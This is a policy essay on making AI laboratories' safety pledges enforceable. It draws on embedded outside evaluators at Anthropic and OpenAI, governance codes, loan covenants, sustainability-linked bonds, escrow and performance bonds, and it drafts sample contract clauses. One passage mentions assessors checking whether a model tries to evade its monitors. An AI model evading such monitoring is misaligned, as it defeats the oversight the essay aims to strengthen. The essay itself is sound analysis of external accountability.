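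Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

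On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes their terms at length. OpenAI had already tried out a similar arrangement in the summer, before the promise, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the conditions. They vary widely:

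| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two researchers, three weeks | An escort on site, and devices that stayed on the premises | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a summary. OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six researchers | Roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, and METR may dispute the removals in public |
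| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models and records, and staff on an approved list | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models, test results and staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's November agreement with OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

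Critics immediately complained that none of this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the staff's Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses.

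Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated grounds for the dismissals involved sharing information with outside safety collaborators. The dismissals give the three a grievance, but may also make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presented the programme as support for the White House accord. The programme may well satisfy the accord's requirement to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, though Altman had promised more than the accord requires.

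AI companies have good reasons for some of the limits. They fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and each new person with access to unreleased models gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Position* (2025), a paper on the outside evaluation of proprietary AI systems, identifies this tension between access and security as a reason many companies hesitate to let evaluators in.

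Secrecy doesn't justify every restriction, however. Anthropic has much the same secrets and rivals as OpenAI, and it protects itself without an approved list of employees. It has a short list of things that METR may not publish, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. OpenAI has more assessors to supervise, which may explain part of the difference, but an approved list mostly protects the company from unwelcome findings.

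The complaint about OpenAI matters more when an assessor is checking whether managers kept a promise than when she is checking whether a model tries to evade its monitors. She may need little more than the model, the logs and enough computing power to test the model, but to check the promise she needs to talk to the people who asked for chips and didn't get them. Mowshowitz observes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so the programme does almost nothing yet to raise p for a pledge like the laboratory's.

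Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect, because METR will also assess the company's practices. Its weakness is size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory. Anthropic had compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get entire teams. Short visits are worse still. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they trusted less than their own. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had reported this limitation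 themselves.)

### Governance codes and climate targets

Britain's long-established "comply or explain" system makes companies report on standards that they are free not to follow. A listed company can depart from any provision of the UK Corporate Governance Code, such as the one that calls for a separate chair and chief executive, but it must disclose the departure and give its reasons.

The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, reviewed 100 randomly chosen companies in 2026. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the review found 39% had departed from at least one provision, up from 25% in 2025 and 28% in 2024. If the 2025 sample was the same size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty, so the rise is probably real. It could still have an innocent cause, because this was the first review under a new version of the code, and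 the long-run share is about a third.

The code allows departures, so they are not breaches. More important for AI pledges, nearly all the companies identified the provisions they had not followed. In the White House scores, by contrast, an outsider can't tell whether a blank means that a company failed to act or that it didn't report what it did. A similar rule for the 2023 commitments would have required each company to admit which ones it had not fulfilled.

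The explanations were often poor, and the council has asked for better ones. The system makes departures easy to detect but leaves the response to shareholders, who may not care. For an AI company, it would work best if someone who reads the report has the power to respond.

In climate policy, an outside body called the Science Based Targets initiative checks whether a company's emissions target is consistent with climate science before the company relies on it. A Canadian study compared eight corporate climate strategies and found that only a validated target coincided with lower emissions from a company's operations. The link was stronger the longer the target had been in place. This account comes from G&A (2026), a consultancy that sells help with setting such targets and relied on a report by the news site Trellis.

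The reported result is an association and doesn't establish that validation caused the cuts. A company that already plans to cut its emissions has more reason to submit a target than one that doesn't. The effect of time fits either explanation, because validation might work slowly, or the keenest companies might have signed up first. The result could also be a fluke, since eight strategies were tested. If all eight were useless and each had an independent 5% chance of looking effective, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one did. Stronger evidence would come from comparing each company's emissions before and after validation with those of similar companies still waiting for approval.

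The laboratory could have an outside body validate its definition of safety research before 2027. This would be worth doing even if the climate study shows only selection, because if committed laboratories are more likely to seek validation, seeking it gives outsiders some evidence of commitment.

### A reporting clause for the laboratory

The laboratory's benchmark clause already requires an outside accountant to check its figures, but leaves the choice of accountant to the laboratory. The centre shouldn't choose alone either, since it gains from a shortfall. A new clause could replace the accountant with an auditor whom neither side controls:

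> The Laboratory will label each computing job as safety research or other work when the job starts, and will keep the logs for six years. Each year the parties will draw an auditor by lot from five firms that both parties have approved and that do no other business with either. The Laboratory will pay the auditor a fee fixed before the draw. The auditor may inspect any log or invoice and speak to any employee in private. By 31 January the auditor will send its full findings to the Centre and to the Laboratory's board, and publish a report. The Laboratory may remove only customer data, security details and the designs of unreleased models from the published report, and the auditor may describe what the Laboratory removed and how this affects the conclusions. The Laboratory will publish its reasons for any shortfall.

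Labelling each job at the start makes it harder to relabel product tests in December. Keeping logs for six years means the 2027 logs will still be available throughout the four years that California allows for a claim on a written contract. The random draw follows the Gujarat experiment, and the last sentence borrows from the British code.

The auditor's task is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic, so a small team can do it by sampling. Suppose 5% of the chip-hours the laboratory counts as safety research went to product testing. If the auditor picks 60 of those chip-hours at random and looks at the jobs behind them, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is about 95%. If she recognises only half of the mislabelled jobs she sees, her chance of catching one is still about 78%. Sampling by hours rather than by jobs prevents the laboratory from hiding product testing in a few very large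 jobs.

What counts as safety research may still be hard to define. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors check how much compute goes to safety, and that the company be required to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. A company that disguised commercial research as safety work would then be giving it to its rivals. Some real safety research, such as work on how to defeat a model's safeguards, would need an exemption, and the company would be tempted to claim that exemption for its disguised commercial research.

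If the clause raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss needed to deter the laboratory from skipping a year falls from $400 million to $250 million ($200 million ÷ 0.8). The laboratory would already owe the centre $200 million of compute, so lost trust would have to make up only $50 million of the loss, down from $200 million.

Audits make an even bigger difference to padding. In the earlier example, the laboratory passed off product testing as safety research, and deterring that $100 million breach required a potential loss of $1 billion. If an auditor would catch the breach eight times in ten, a potential loss of $125 million is enough.

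The figure of 0.8 is only a guess, and a dishonest laboratory could keep false logs. But even if p were 1, a laboratory would profit from skipping a year unless it stood to lose more than $200 million.

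## Triggers borrowed from loan agreements

A bank that makes a seven-year loan has much the same problem as the university centre. It wants the borrower to behave a certain way in year five, long after the borrower has received the money, and it can't count on a court to order good management. Banks therefore write triggers into the loan agreement, attaching a consequence to each event that would worry them. In the incentive condition, a trigger raises S, the enforceable penalty.

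### What happens when a borrower breaks its word

Suppose a manufacturer owes a group of banks $500 million and earns $130 million a year. The loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises about how the company will run its business. One covenant requires the company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. Every quarter the finance director signs a compliance certificate showing the calculation. If earnings fall to $110 million, the ratio rises from about 3.8 to about 4.5, and the next certificate has to report a breach.

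The banks notify the company of the breach. Many agreements then allow a cure period, often about 30 days for a late report but only a few days for a missed payment. A company can't restore a year's earnings in a month, so shareholders usually cure a broken ratio by putting in new money. If the company doesn't repair the breach in time, an event of default occurs, and the agreement lets the banks stop lending and demand the whole $500 million at once. Courts readily enforce that demand, because a debt is a fixed sum and the judge has nothing to supervise.

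Under a cross-default clause, a default on one loan counts as a default on another, so a second bank can demand repayment even though the company has never missed a payment to it. A narrower version applies only if the first bank has demanded repayment.

Banks seldom demand immediate repayment. Hardly any company can find $500 million overnight, and if this one went bankrupt, the banks might recover only part of their money after years of proceedings. They usually waive the breach in exchange for new terms, such as a fee of 0.25% ($1.25 million), an interest rate half a point higher ($2.5 million a year) and a ban on dividends until the ratio is below four again. The company accepts these terms because the banks could otherwise demand the full $500 million.

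This power affects how companies behave. The economists Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi examined the filings of American companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10% and 20% reported breaking a financial covenant each year. Afterwards, these companies cut investment, acquisitions and payouts to shareholders, and replaced their chief executives more often. A struggling company might do all this anyway, but the changes coincided with new and stricter loan terms.

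A safety covenant would probably have less effect, because a bank has little reason to enforce it. A worsening debt ratio puts the bank's money at risk, but a laboratory that skips $200 million of safety research has $200 million more to repay its loans, at least until something goes wrong. An ordinary bank would probably waive the breach for a small fee. The laboratory needs either a lender that cares about the research or a consequence that follows automatically.

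### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

Sustainability-linked bonds work in the second way. The company sets a target for an indicator it chooses, such as its emissions, and an observation date for checking the result. If it has missed the target, the interest rate rises by a fixed amount, called the step-up, usually until the bond matures. The company can spend the borrowed money on anything.

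*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, a bond that the Italian power company Enel sold in October 2020. It paid 1% a year until 2027, and the rate would have risen to 1.25% if renewable sources had made up less than 60% of Enel's generating capacity by 2022. Enel reached 63%, so the rate didn't change. Some later Enel bonds tied the start of any increase to a report by an outside verifier. The 2020 bond's potential increase of 0.25 percentage points was also typical, since the law firm CMS found that missing the targets costs most issuers between 0.1 and 0.5 of a point. CMS also found that the penalties on sustainability-linked loans are smaller.

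Enel missed another target the next year. It had committed to emitting no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023 but emitted 160, about 8% over the limit. As a result, the interest rate on €10.2 billion of its bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) puts the cost at €25 million a year, and at up to about €96 million if all the bonds run to maturity. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* gives a lower total of around €83 million. The target also affected Enel's borrowing from banks, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) counted over $26 billion of debt whose rate depended on it.

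Enel had a good excuse for missing its emissions target. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than planned, and Enel said it would otherwise have met the target. It had cut its emissions per kilowatt-hour by 30% in a year, though partly by selling its Russian power stations rather than closing them. It still paid the higher interest rate. In the same position, an AI company with a general right to revise its pledge could have cited the war and changed the target.

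The payment was small for a company of Enel's size. Before the miss, IEEFA, an institute that studies energy finance, had called the financial consequences "highly limited". The bondholders who received the payment also had little reason to press Enel to meet its emissions target, since they profited when it missed. On the day Enel notified investors of the higher rates, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

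At about the same time, Enel became vaguer about a different promise, which had no step-up attached. It had previously said that all its future senior bonds would be sustainability-linked. GlobalCapital noticed that the report disclosing the miss did not repeat this promise and asked whether it still stood. Enel replied only that it would continue to issue such bonds.

### Whether the step-up changes what companies do

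Berrada and colleagues work out how large a step-up has to be. A company makes the effort to reach its target if

penalty × (rise in the chance of success) ÷ (1 + interest rate) > cost of the effort.

Suppose an effort that costs $10 million raises the chance of reaching the target from 40% to 90%, and the interest rate is 5%. To make the effort worthwhile, the penalty must be more than $21 million, because the effort changes the outcome in only half of cases and the company would pay the penalty a year later. A spending pledge with the same cost needs a smaller penalty, because a company that buys the compute is sure to meet its target. A penalty slightly above the cost is enough if someone is certain to notice a breach.

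They also studied the issuers, identifying 100 companies behind 336 bonds sold between December 2018 and February 2022. After a company sold such a bond, its emissions per unit of revenue fell about 7 percentage points a year faster than those of companies that had sold none. That is a big difference, since the average yearly fall was about 6%. But they found no clear effect on total emissions. If a company's revenue grows by 7% while its emissions stay the same, its emissions per unit of revenue fall by 6.5%.

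Berrada and colleagues take the faster decline in emissions as a sign that the average step-up is large enough to matter. Another possible explanation is that the companies selling these bonds had already planned to cut emissions. Their emissions had not been falling unusually fast before the sale, so they had not already started those cuts, but they may have been about to.

Evidence from bank loans is less favourable. De Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella (2026), in *Do sustainable loans deliver?*, followed the borrowers behind 3,859 large loans made between 2018 and 2022, of which 196 were sustainability-linked. Borrowers' emissions did not change significantly in the three years after a linked loan. Only 44 of the 196 loans had clear and measurable targets, and even these borrowers did not cut emissions more than the rest, although their environmental ratings improved by comparison. Green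 loans, which a company may spend only on environmental projects, were followed by large falls in emissions, but there were only 30 of them, so a few unusual borrowers could account for the result.

The effects are probably weak partly because companies design the penalties themselves. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, studied 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021. The test came on average 57% of the way through the bond's life if missing the target would raise the interest rate, but only 36% of the way through if meeting it would lower the rate. Companies therefore tended to start paying penalties late and collecting rewards early. Each additional quarter-point of penalty was also associated with a test date that was later by 11% of the bond's life.

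On a ten-year bond of $1 billion, a step-up of 0.25 points costs $2.5 million a year. If the test comes 57% of the way through the bond's life, a company that misses its target pays the step-up for about 4.3 years, or $10.7 million in total. If the company doubles the step-up but also moves the test later by 11% of the bond's life, it pays about $15.9 million, which is only about 50% more.

Many bonds also let the company repay early, often on a date close to the test. A company that expects to miss its target can replace the bond with a new one and pay little or no step-up. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that companies with weak credit ratings were especially likely to have this option, and that heavy polluters were more likely to have late test dates.

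A company might even profit from missing its target. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite a study by Kölbel and Lambillon, who compared 102 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. The linked bonds' starting interest rates were lower by an average of 0.292 percentage points, while the average step-up, the rate increase after a missed target, was 0.266 points. At those averages, a company with a seven-year, $1 billion bond tested after four years would save $20.4 million in interest and pay back only $8 million if it missed the target. Berrada and colleagues object that investors accept a lower starting rate partly because they may collect the step-up later. They also cite Feldhütter and colleagues, who estimate the saving at only 0.01 to 0.02 points, in which case a miss would cost the company money.

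The dispute is mainly about which companies would sell such a bond. Once a company has sold one, the lower starting rate no longer affects its decision to meet the target, because it gets that rate either way. But if Kölbel and Lambillon are right, a company with no intention of meeting its target could sell a bond for the savings and the good publicity.

### A shrinking market with more misses

Companies now sell far fewer of these bonds. Berrada and colleagues put sales at about $160 billion in 2021, though other counts are closer to $100 billion. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, counted only about $3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth quarter in a row at that level, according to ESG Today's *Green Bond Issuance Hits New Record in Q2 2026* (2026). AFME's *Sustainable Finance Report* (2026) shows that European sales fell by almost 90% in a year, to €0.52 billion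 in the first quarter. ING's *Global sustainable finance 2026* (2026) estimates that linked bonds and loans together fell from 35% of all sustainable debt in 2022 to just over 10% in 2025, although its figures probably leave out some private loans.

GlobalCapital mostly blames fear of greenwashing. Critics complained that the targets were too easy, and banks did not want to promote a product that their regulators might criticise. Investors who care about the climate also seem to prefer green bonds. The bonds that companies still sell may be better. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* found that 40% of the 2025 volume met the Initiative's standard, the highest share it has recorded.

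Many of the older bonds have now reached their test dates. More than 250 tests fell due in 2025, up from roughly 24 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year or Pay Up* (2025). Public Power Corporation in Greece was one of the first companies to miss its target, in 2022, and the half-point increase in interest on €775 million of debt cost it about €4 million a year (S&P Global, 2023). The Swiss power producer Axpo later missed renewable capacity targets on three bonds and agreed to pay, according to Net Zero Investor. Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor have also missed targets.

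A few misses are a healthy sign, since a target that nobody misses is probably too easy. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute analysed 17 bonds in 2024 and found that four had missed their targets. But Michaël Soued, a fund manager quoted in Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*, thinks the penalties are too small to influence large companies with plenty of cash. He thinks they worry more that investors will charge them extra the next time they borrow. If so, the main deterrent is lost trust (R), and the contract mainly makes the failure public.

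### The rule against penalties

A larger penalty could help, but courts limit its size. If the laboratory promised to pay $1 billion for any shortfall, however small, a judge would almost certainly refuse to enforce the promise. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, agreed damages must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it.

English law is more flexible. Since 2015, courts there have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other side has in seeing the promise kept. In one of the two cases that set this test, Barry Beavis objected to an £85 charge for overstaying the limit in a free car park by almost an hour. His delay had cost the parking company no money, but he had to pay because the company had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces for other drivers.

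A foundation that lends money to support safety research would have such an interest, but a commercial bank would find it harder to show one. English courts have accepted a modest rise in interest after a default, including one percentage point in a 1996 case about a loan to the Bank of Zambia, because a borrower in default is riskier to lend to. Skipping safety research doesn't make a laboratory riskier to lend to in the short run, so a bank could not easily defend a two-point rise on that ground.

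Lawyers can often avoid the problem by making the higher rate the loan's standard rate, because the English rule covers only what a party owes for breaking a contract. Suppose the loan costs 7.6% a year, or 5.6% in any year when an auditor certifies that the laboratory has met its target. A laboratory that misses the target pays the standard rate but hasn't broken the agreement. Berrada and colleagues show that a discount for success creates the same incentive as a surcharge for failure.

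Judges look at the substance of a clause as well as its wording, so the two rates need a commercial explanation. Suppose the lenders would normally charge 6% and expect the laboratory to miss its target one year in five. If they charge 5.6% in years when it meets the target and 7.6% in years when it misses, they still expect to earn 6% on average (0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 7.6). A laboratory that is more reliable than its lenders think would pay less than 6% on average, so it has a reason to agree. If it always meets its target, it saves 0.4 percentage points, or $40 million a year on $10 billion of debt.

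Even so, Lefournier (2023) calls the step-up structurally flawed because a large one suits neither the company nor the investors. This is consistent with the small step-ups most companies choose. A laboratory can't expect the bond market to demand a large step-up, so it would have to want one itself because it makes the pledge believable.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

AI safety frameworks also consist largely of triggers, with a dangerous capability as the condition and extra safeguards or a halt as the consequence. In December 2025, METR counted nine frameworks out of twelve with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six had both, five had only one, and Cohere's had neither. (Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR counted.)

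The conditions are much less exact than a debt ratio. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft deliberately defined its thresholds in words because the understanding of these risks is still developing. That is sensible, but a vague condition gives a great deal of power to whoever decides whether a model has met it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group approves the scenarios behind the thresholds. Amazon's framework says that once tests show a model has crossed a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", and that team built the model and presumably wants to release it.

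| | Bank loan | Sustainability-linked bond | Typical AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A financial ratio or a listed event | A measured target | A capability, usually described in words |
| Who establishes the breach | The borrower certifies, and the lenders can challenge it | Often an outside verifier | The company |
| Time for repair | Days or weeks | None after the test date | Usually not stated |
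| Consequence | Higher price, tighter terms or early repayment | Higher interest | More safeguards, a delay or a halt |
| Who can waive it | The lenders | The bondholders | The company |

Breaching an AI framework could have far more severe consequences than Enel's quarter-point interest rate increase, because a company could lose its leading product if it had to halt. But the company declares its own breach and can then excuse itself, either by judging its safeguards adequate or by changing the framework, as Anthropic did in version 3.0. The same powers would let a borrower avoid ever defaulting on a loan.

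The framework could give an outside evaluator the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The company would then have to keep the model from the public until the same evaluator accepted its safeguards. Loan agreements usually allow a cure period, in which the borrower can fix a breach before the lender acts. Here the restriction would apply immediately, because a dangerous model can do harm on the day it is released, while little happens if a bank waits 30 days for a late report.

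The compliance certificate is also worth copying. A borrower can't avoid a default by declining to calculate its debt ratio, because failing to deliver the certificate is itself a breach. Similarly, a framework could treat a threshold as crossed if the company hasn't completed the relevant tests by a set date, so that the company would gain nothing by delaying an unwelcome test.

The evaluator would sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken halt might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies would reasonably want a second evaluator to hear an appeal within days. They would also have to give up the power to waive the halt by amending the framework, since a company could otherwise weaken the threshold after the evaluator ruled against it. The framework could, for instance, require the evaluator's consent to any such change.

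### Graded triggers for the laboratory

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory owes $10 billion. An interest step-up of 0.25 percentage points, like Enel's, would cost it $25 million a year, while skipping its safety research would save $200 million. To match that saving, the step-up would have to be 2 points if detection were certain, or 2.5 points with the auditor's assumed 0.8 chance of detection.

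The step-up doesn't have to do all the work, however. The laboratory already owes the university centre $200 million of compute if the auditor finds that it has skipped a year, which leaves $50 million for lost trust or something else to cover. Half a point of interest would cover it. The clause below goes somewhat further, in case the auditor is less reliable than everyone hopes:

> The Loans run until 31 March 2033 at 7.6% a year, less a discount of 2 percentage points. Each 1 April from 2028, the Laboratory loses 0.05 points of the discount for every $10 million by which it fell short of its safety-research commitment for the previous calendar year, if the auditor found the shortfall and the Laboratory had not reported it by 15 January. It loses another 0.05 points for every $10 million still missing on 31 March. Each reduction lasts twelve months and cannot exceed 2 points in total. If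 more than $100 million is still missing on 31 March in two consecutive years, the Laboratory may not start a training run costing more than $100 million until it has made up the whole shortfall. If it does, that is an event of default, and the lenders may demand repayment on 60 days' notice. No waiver takes effect without the Centre's written consent. The Laboratory may repay early only by replacing the Loans with others on these terms.

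The cost now depends on what the laboratory does about a shortfall of $200 million, and on whether it was honest:

| What the laboratory does | Extra interest | Compute it must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the shortfall and makes it up by 31 March | None | None |
| Hides it, gets caught and makes it up by 31 March | $100 million | None |
| Reports it but refuses to make it up | $100 million | $200 million |
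| Hides it, gets caught and refuses to make it up | $200 million | $200 million |

Suppose the laboratory hides the $200 million shortfall and plans to make it up only if the auditor finds it. If caught, it would spend $200 million on the missing compute and $100 million on extra interest. With an 80% chance of being caught, its expected cost is $240 million, which is $40 million more than complying would cost, even without any damage to its reputation. The extra interest is proportional to the shortfall, so a smaller breach would also lose money on average. Hiding a $100 million shortfall would have an expected cost of $120 million, compared with $100 million for complying.

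A laboratory faces no penalty for an honest mistake if it repairs the mistake on time. Without this exemption, a harsh trigger would encourage managers to conceal a small problem until it became a large one.

Several other loan terms address the weaknesses of the bonds. The rate resets each year, whereas a company that misses the target on an ordinary sustainability-linked bond gains nothing from reaching it later. The loans outlast the pledge by fifteen months, so a shortfall in 2031 still costs a full year of extra interest. The laboratory can't avoid the extra interest by borrowing elsewhere. That interest goes to the lenders, not the centre, so the centre has no financial reason to refuse a sensible waiver.

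The limit on training runs applies before early repayment because the lenders would be reluctant to demand $10 billion over a missed research target, and the laboratory would know it. The limit is a more believable threat because it costs the lenders nothing and courts are more willing to enforce that kind of promise. If the laboratory starts a run anyway and the lenders prefer to negotiate, the centre can refuse a waiver, which gives it a say in the new terms.

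The laboratory should keep these triggers out of the cross-default clauses in its other debt agreements. Otherwise, one forbidden training run might let every creditor demand immediate repayment. If that bankrupted the laboratory, its safety research would stop, and its creditors might sell its model weights to the highest bidder.

These triggers are of little use for a laboratory that has raised its money by selling shares and has little debt. On $1 billion of debt, the interest rate would have to rise by 20 percentage points to match a $200 million saving. Lenders would be unlikely to offer such terms, and a court might well strike them down as a penalty.

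## Committing money or shares in advance

A laboratory with few loans can still give up control of something valuable before its pledge begins. Suppose it pays $200 million each January into an account that can pay only for that year's safety research. Skipping the research would save it nothing, because it can't get the money back. This reduces G, the gain from breaking the pledge in the incentive condition, almost to zero. Alternatively, the laboratory could hand over a deposit that it gets back in 2032 if it has kept the pledge. Skipping a year would still save $200 million but would put the deposit at risk, so the deposit raises S, the enforceable penalty.

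Both arrangements depend on how hard it would be for the laboratory to take the asset back. The table starts with the form easiest to reverse.

| Form | Who holds the asset | How the donor could reverse it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | The donor | By doing nothing | Elon Musk's promise of SpaceX shares for American children |
| Signed pledge | The donor | By changing her mind, at some cost to her reputation | The Giving Pledge |
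| Company-controlled fund | A company the donor owns | By instructing that company | The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| Escrow or performance bond | A third party, or a third party that guarantees payment | Only with the other side's consent | Coal-mine reclamation bonds |
| Irrevocable gift | The recipient | Hardly ever possible | Warren Buffett's gifts of shares, once made |

Musk's promise consists of a few posts on X. In October 2026 he said he would give a share of SpaceX stock to "every kid in America" the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* valued this at close to $11 billion and noted that he hadn't explained how he would do it.

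The commitment that is hardest to reverse isn't always the best way to influence a company. If a laboratory gives a university $400 million outright, the university is sure of the money, but the laboratory can then skip its own research with no more money at stake. A deposit gives the laboratory a reason to do the research because it can still get the money back.

### How escrow and performance bonds work

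In an escrow, the two sides sign an agreement with a bank or another third party that has no interest in the outcome. The agreement names the sum, the document that will release it (such as an auditor's certificate) and who gets the money in each case. The company deposits the money, and when the document arrives, the bank pays whoever the agreement names, without judging whether the company behaved well. If the two sides send conflicting instructions, the bank usually holds the money until an arbitrator or a court decides.

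A performance bond lets the company commit money without handing over the whole sum in advance. A surety, usually an insurance company, promises the beneficiary that if the company doesn't meet its obligation, the surety will pay up to a stated amount or finish the job itself. The company pays the surety a yearly fee, often between 1% and 3% of that amount, and agrees to repay whatever the surety has to pay out, so the company still bears the penalty as long as it is solvent. Because the surety's own money is at risk, it examines the company before the commitment begins, and if it has doubts it will charge more, demand collateral or refuse.

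A bond can be much cheaper than a deposit. Suppose the laboratory could earn 15% a year by investing $400 million in its own business, but only 4% by holding it as Treasury bills in an escrow account. The deposit would cost it the difference, $44 million a year, or $220 million over five years. A surety charging 2% for a bond of the same size would cost it $8 million a year. But sureties have little experience with AI safety pledges, so they would probably ask for a lot of collateral, which would cancel some of the saving.

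### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

American coal mining has used arrangements like these under a federal law since 1977. A coal company gains nothing more by repairing the land once it has dug up and sold the coal, so the law requires it to post a bond before it gets a permit. The bond must cover the regulator's estimate of what it would cost to hire someone else to restore the site. The regulator can release up to 60% once the company has filled and regraded the land and controlled the drainage, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest until the vegetation has survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions. If the company walks away, the regulator claims the bond and uses the money for the repairs.

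The same law let states accept a self-bond, the company's own promise to pay, if the company passed tests of financial strength. This saved large companies the surety's fee. In May 2015 Wyoming's regulator told one of them, Alpha Natural Resources, that it no longer passed and had 90 days to replace about $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August without replacing them, and the state settled for a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the total.

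Arch Coal and Peabody Energy also went bankrupt within nine months of Alpha. Together, the three companies had about $2 billion in self-bonds, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The states largely avoided paying for the repairs because the companies or their successors posted bonds from outside sureties as they left bankruptcy. If nobody had wanted the mines, there would have been no successor to post a bond. The office suggested that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

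A self-bond fails because it is worth least when the regulator needs it. Alpha's case also shows a weakness of requiring security only after a company gets into trouble. The regulator saw the problem and gave notice, but by then Alpha could not easily have bought a bond.

There is good evidence that bonds from outside sureties change behaviour. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happened after Texas began requiring bonds from oil and gas companies in the early 2000s. Small companies caused less environmental damage, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some of the improvement came from pushing out companies that could not afford a bond. A similar rule for AI might push out small laboratories too, including careful ones.

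### Bonds for AI

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a bond for risks that nobody understands yet, in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990). A company that wants to try something new would deposit the best current estimate of the worst damage it could do. It would get the money back, with some of the interest, as it showed that the damage would be smaller. This would give the company a financial reason to study the risks of its own product.

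This would be attractive for AI if people could agree on the sum. Estimates of the worst damage an AI model could do range from very little to the end of civilisation, and no surety could cover the upper end. The better-developed proposals for AI therefore rely on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance and letting courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Most of this depends on judges and legislatures, so a company can't adopt it by itself.

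A bond for promised spending avoids the difficulty, because everyone knows how much money was promised for a skipped year. It secures only the spending, though, and would not compensate anyone for an accident.

### What large donors have done

Philanthropists have been making large promises for longer than AI companies have. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. By its own description, the pledge is a moral commitment, not a legal contract. A signatory can change the amount, the date and the recipients, or drop out.

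The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated wealth, measured compliance in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). John and Laura Arnold were the only living couple among the original American signatories who had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of 22 signatories who had died, eight (about 36%) had met it. The figure for deceased signatories is the fairer test because the living can still comply through their wills. It may be too low, since some estates take years to settle and the institute could not see every gift. The pledge's organisers called the report misleading for that reason. The institute also estimated that about 80% of what the original signatories had given went to private foundations, which can hold most of it for decades.

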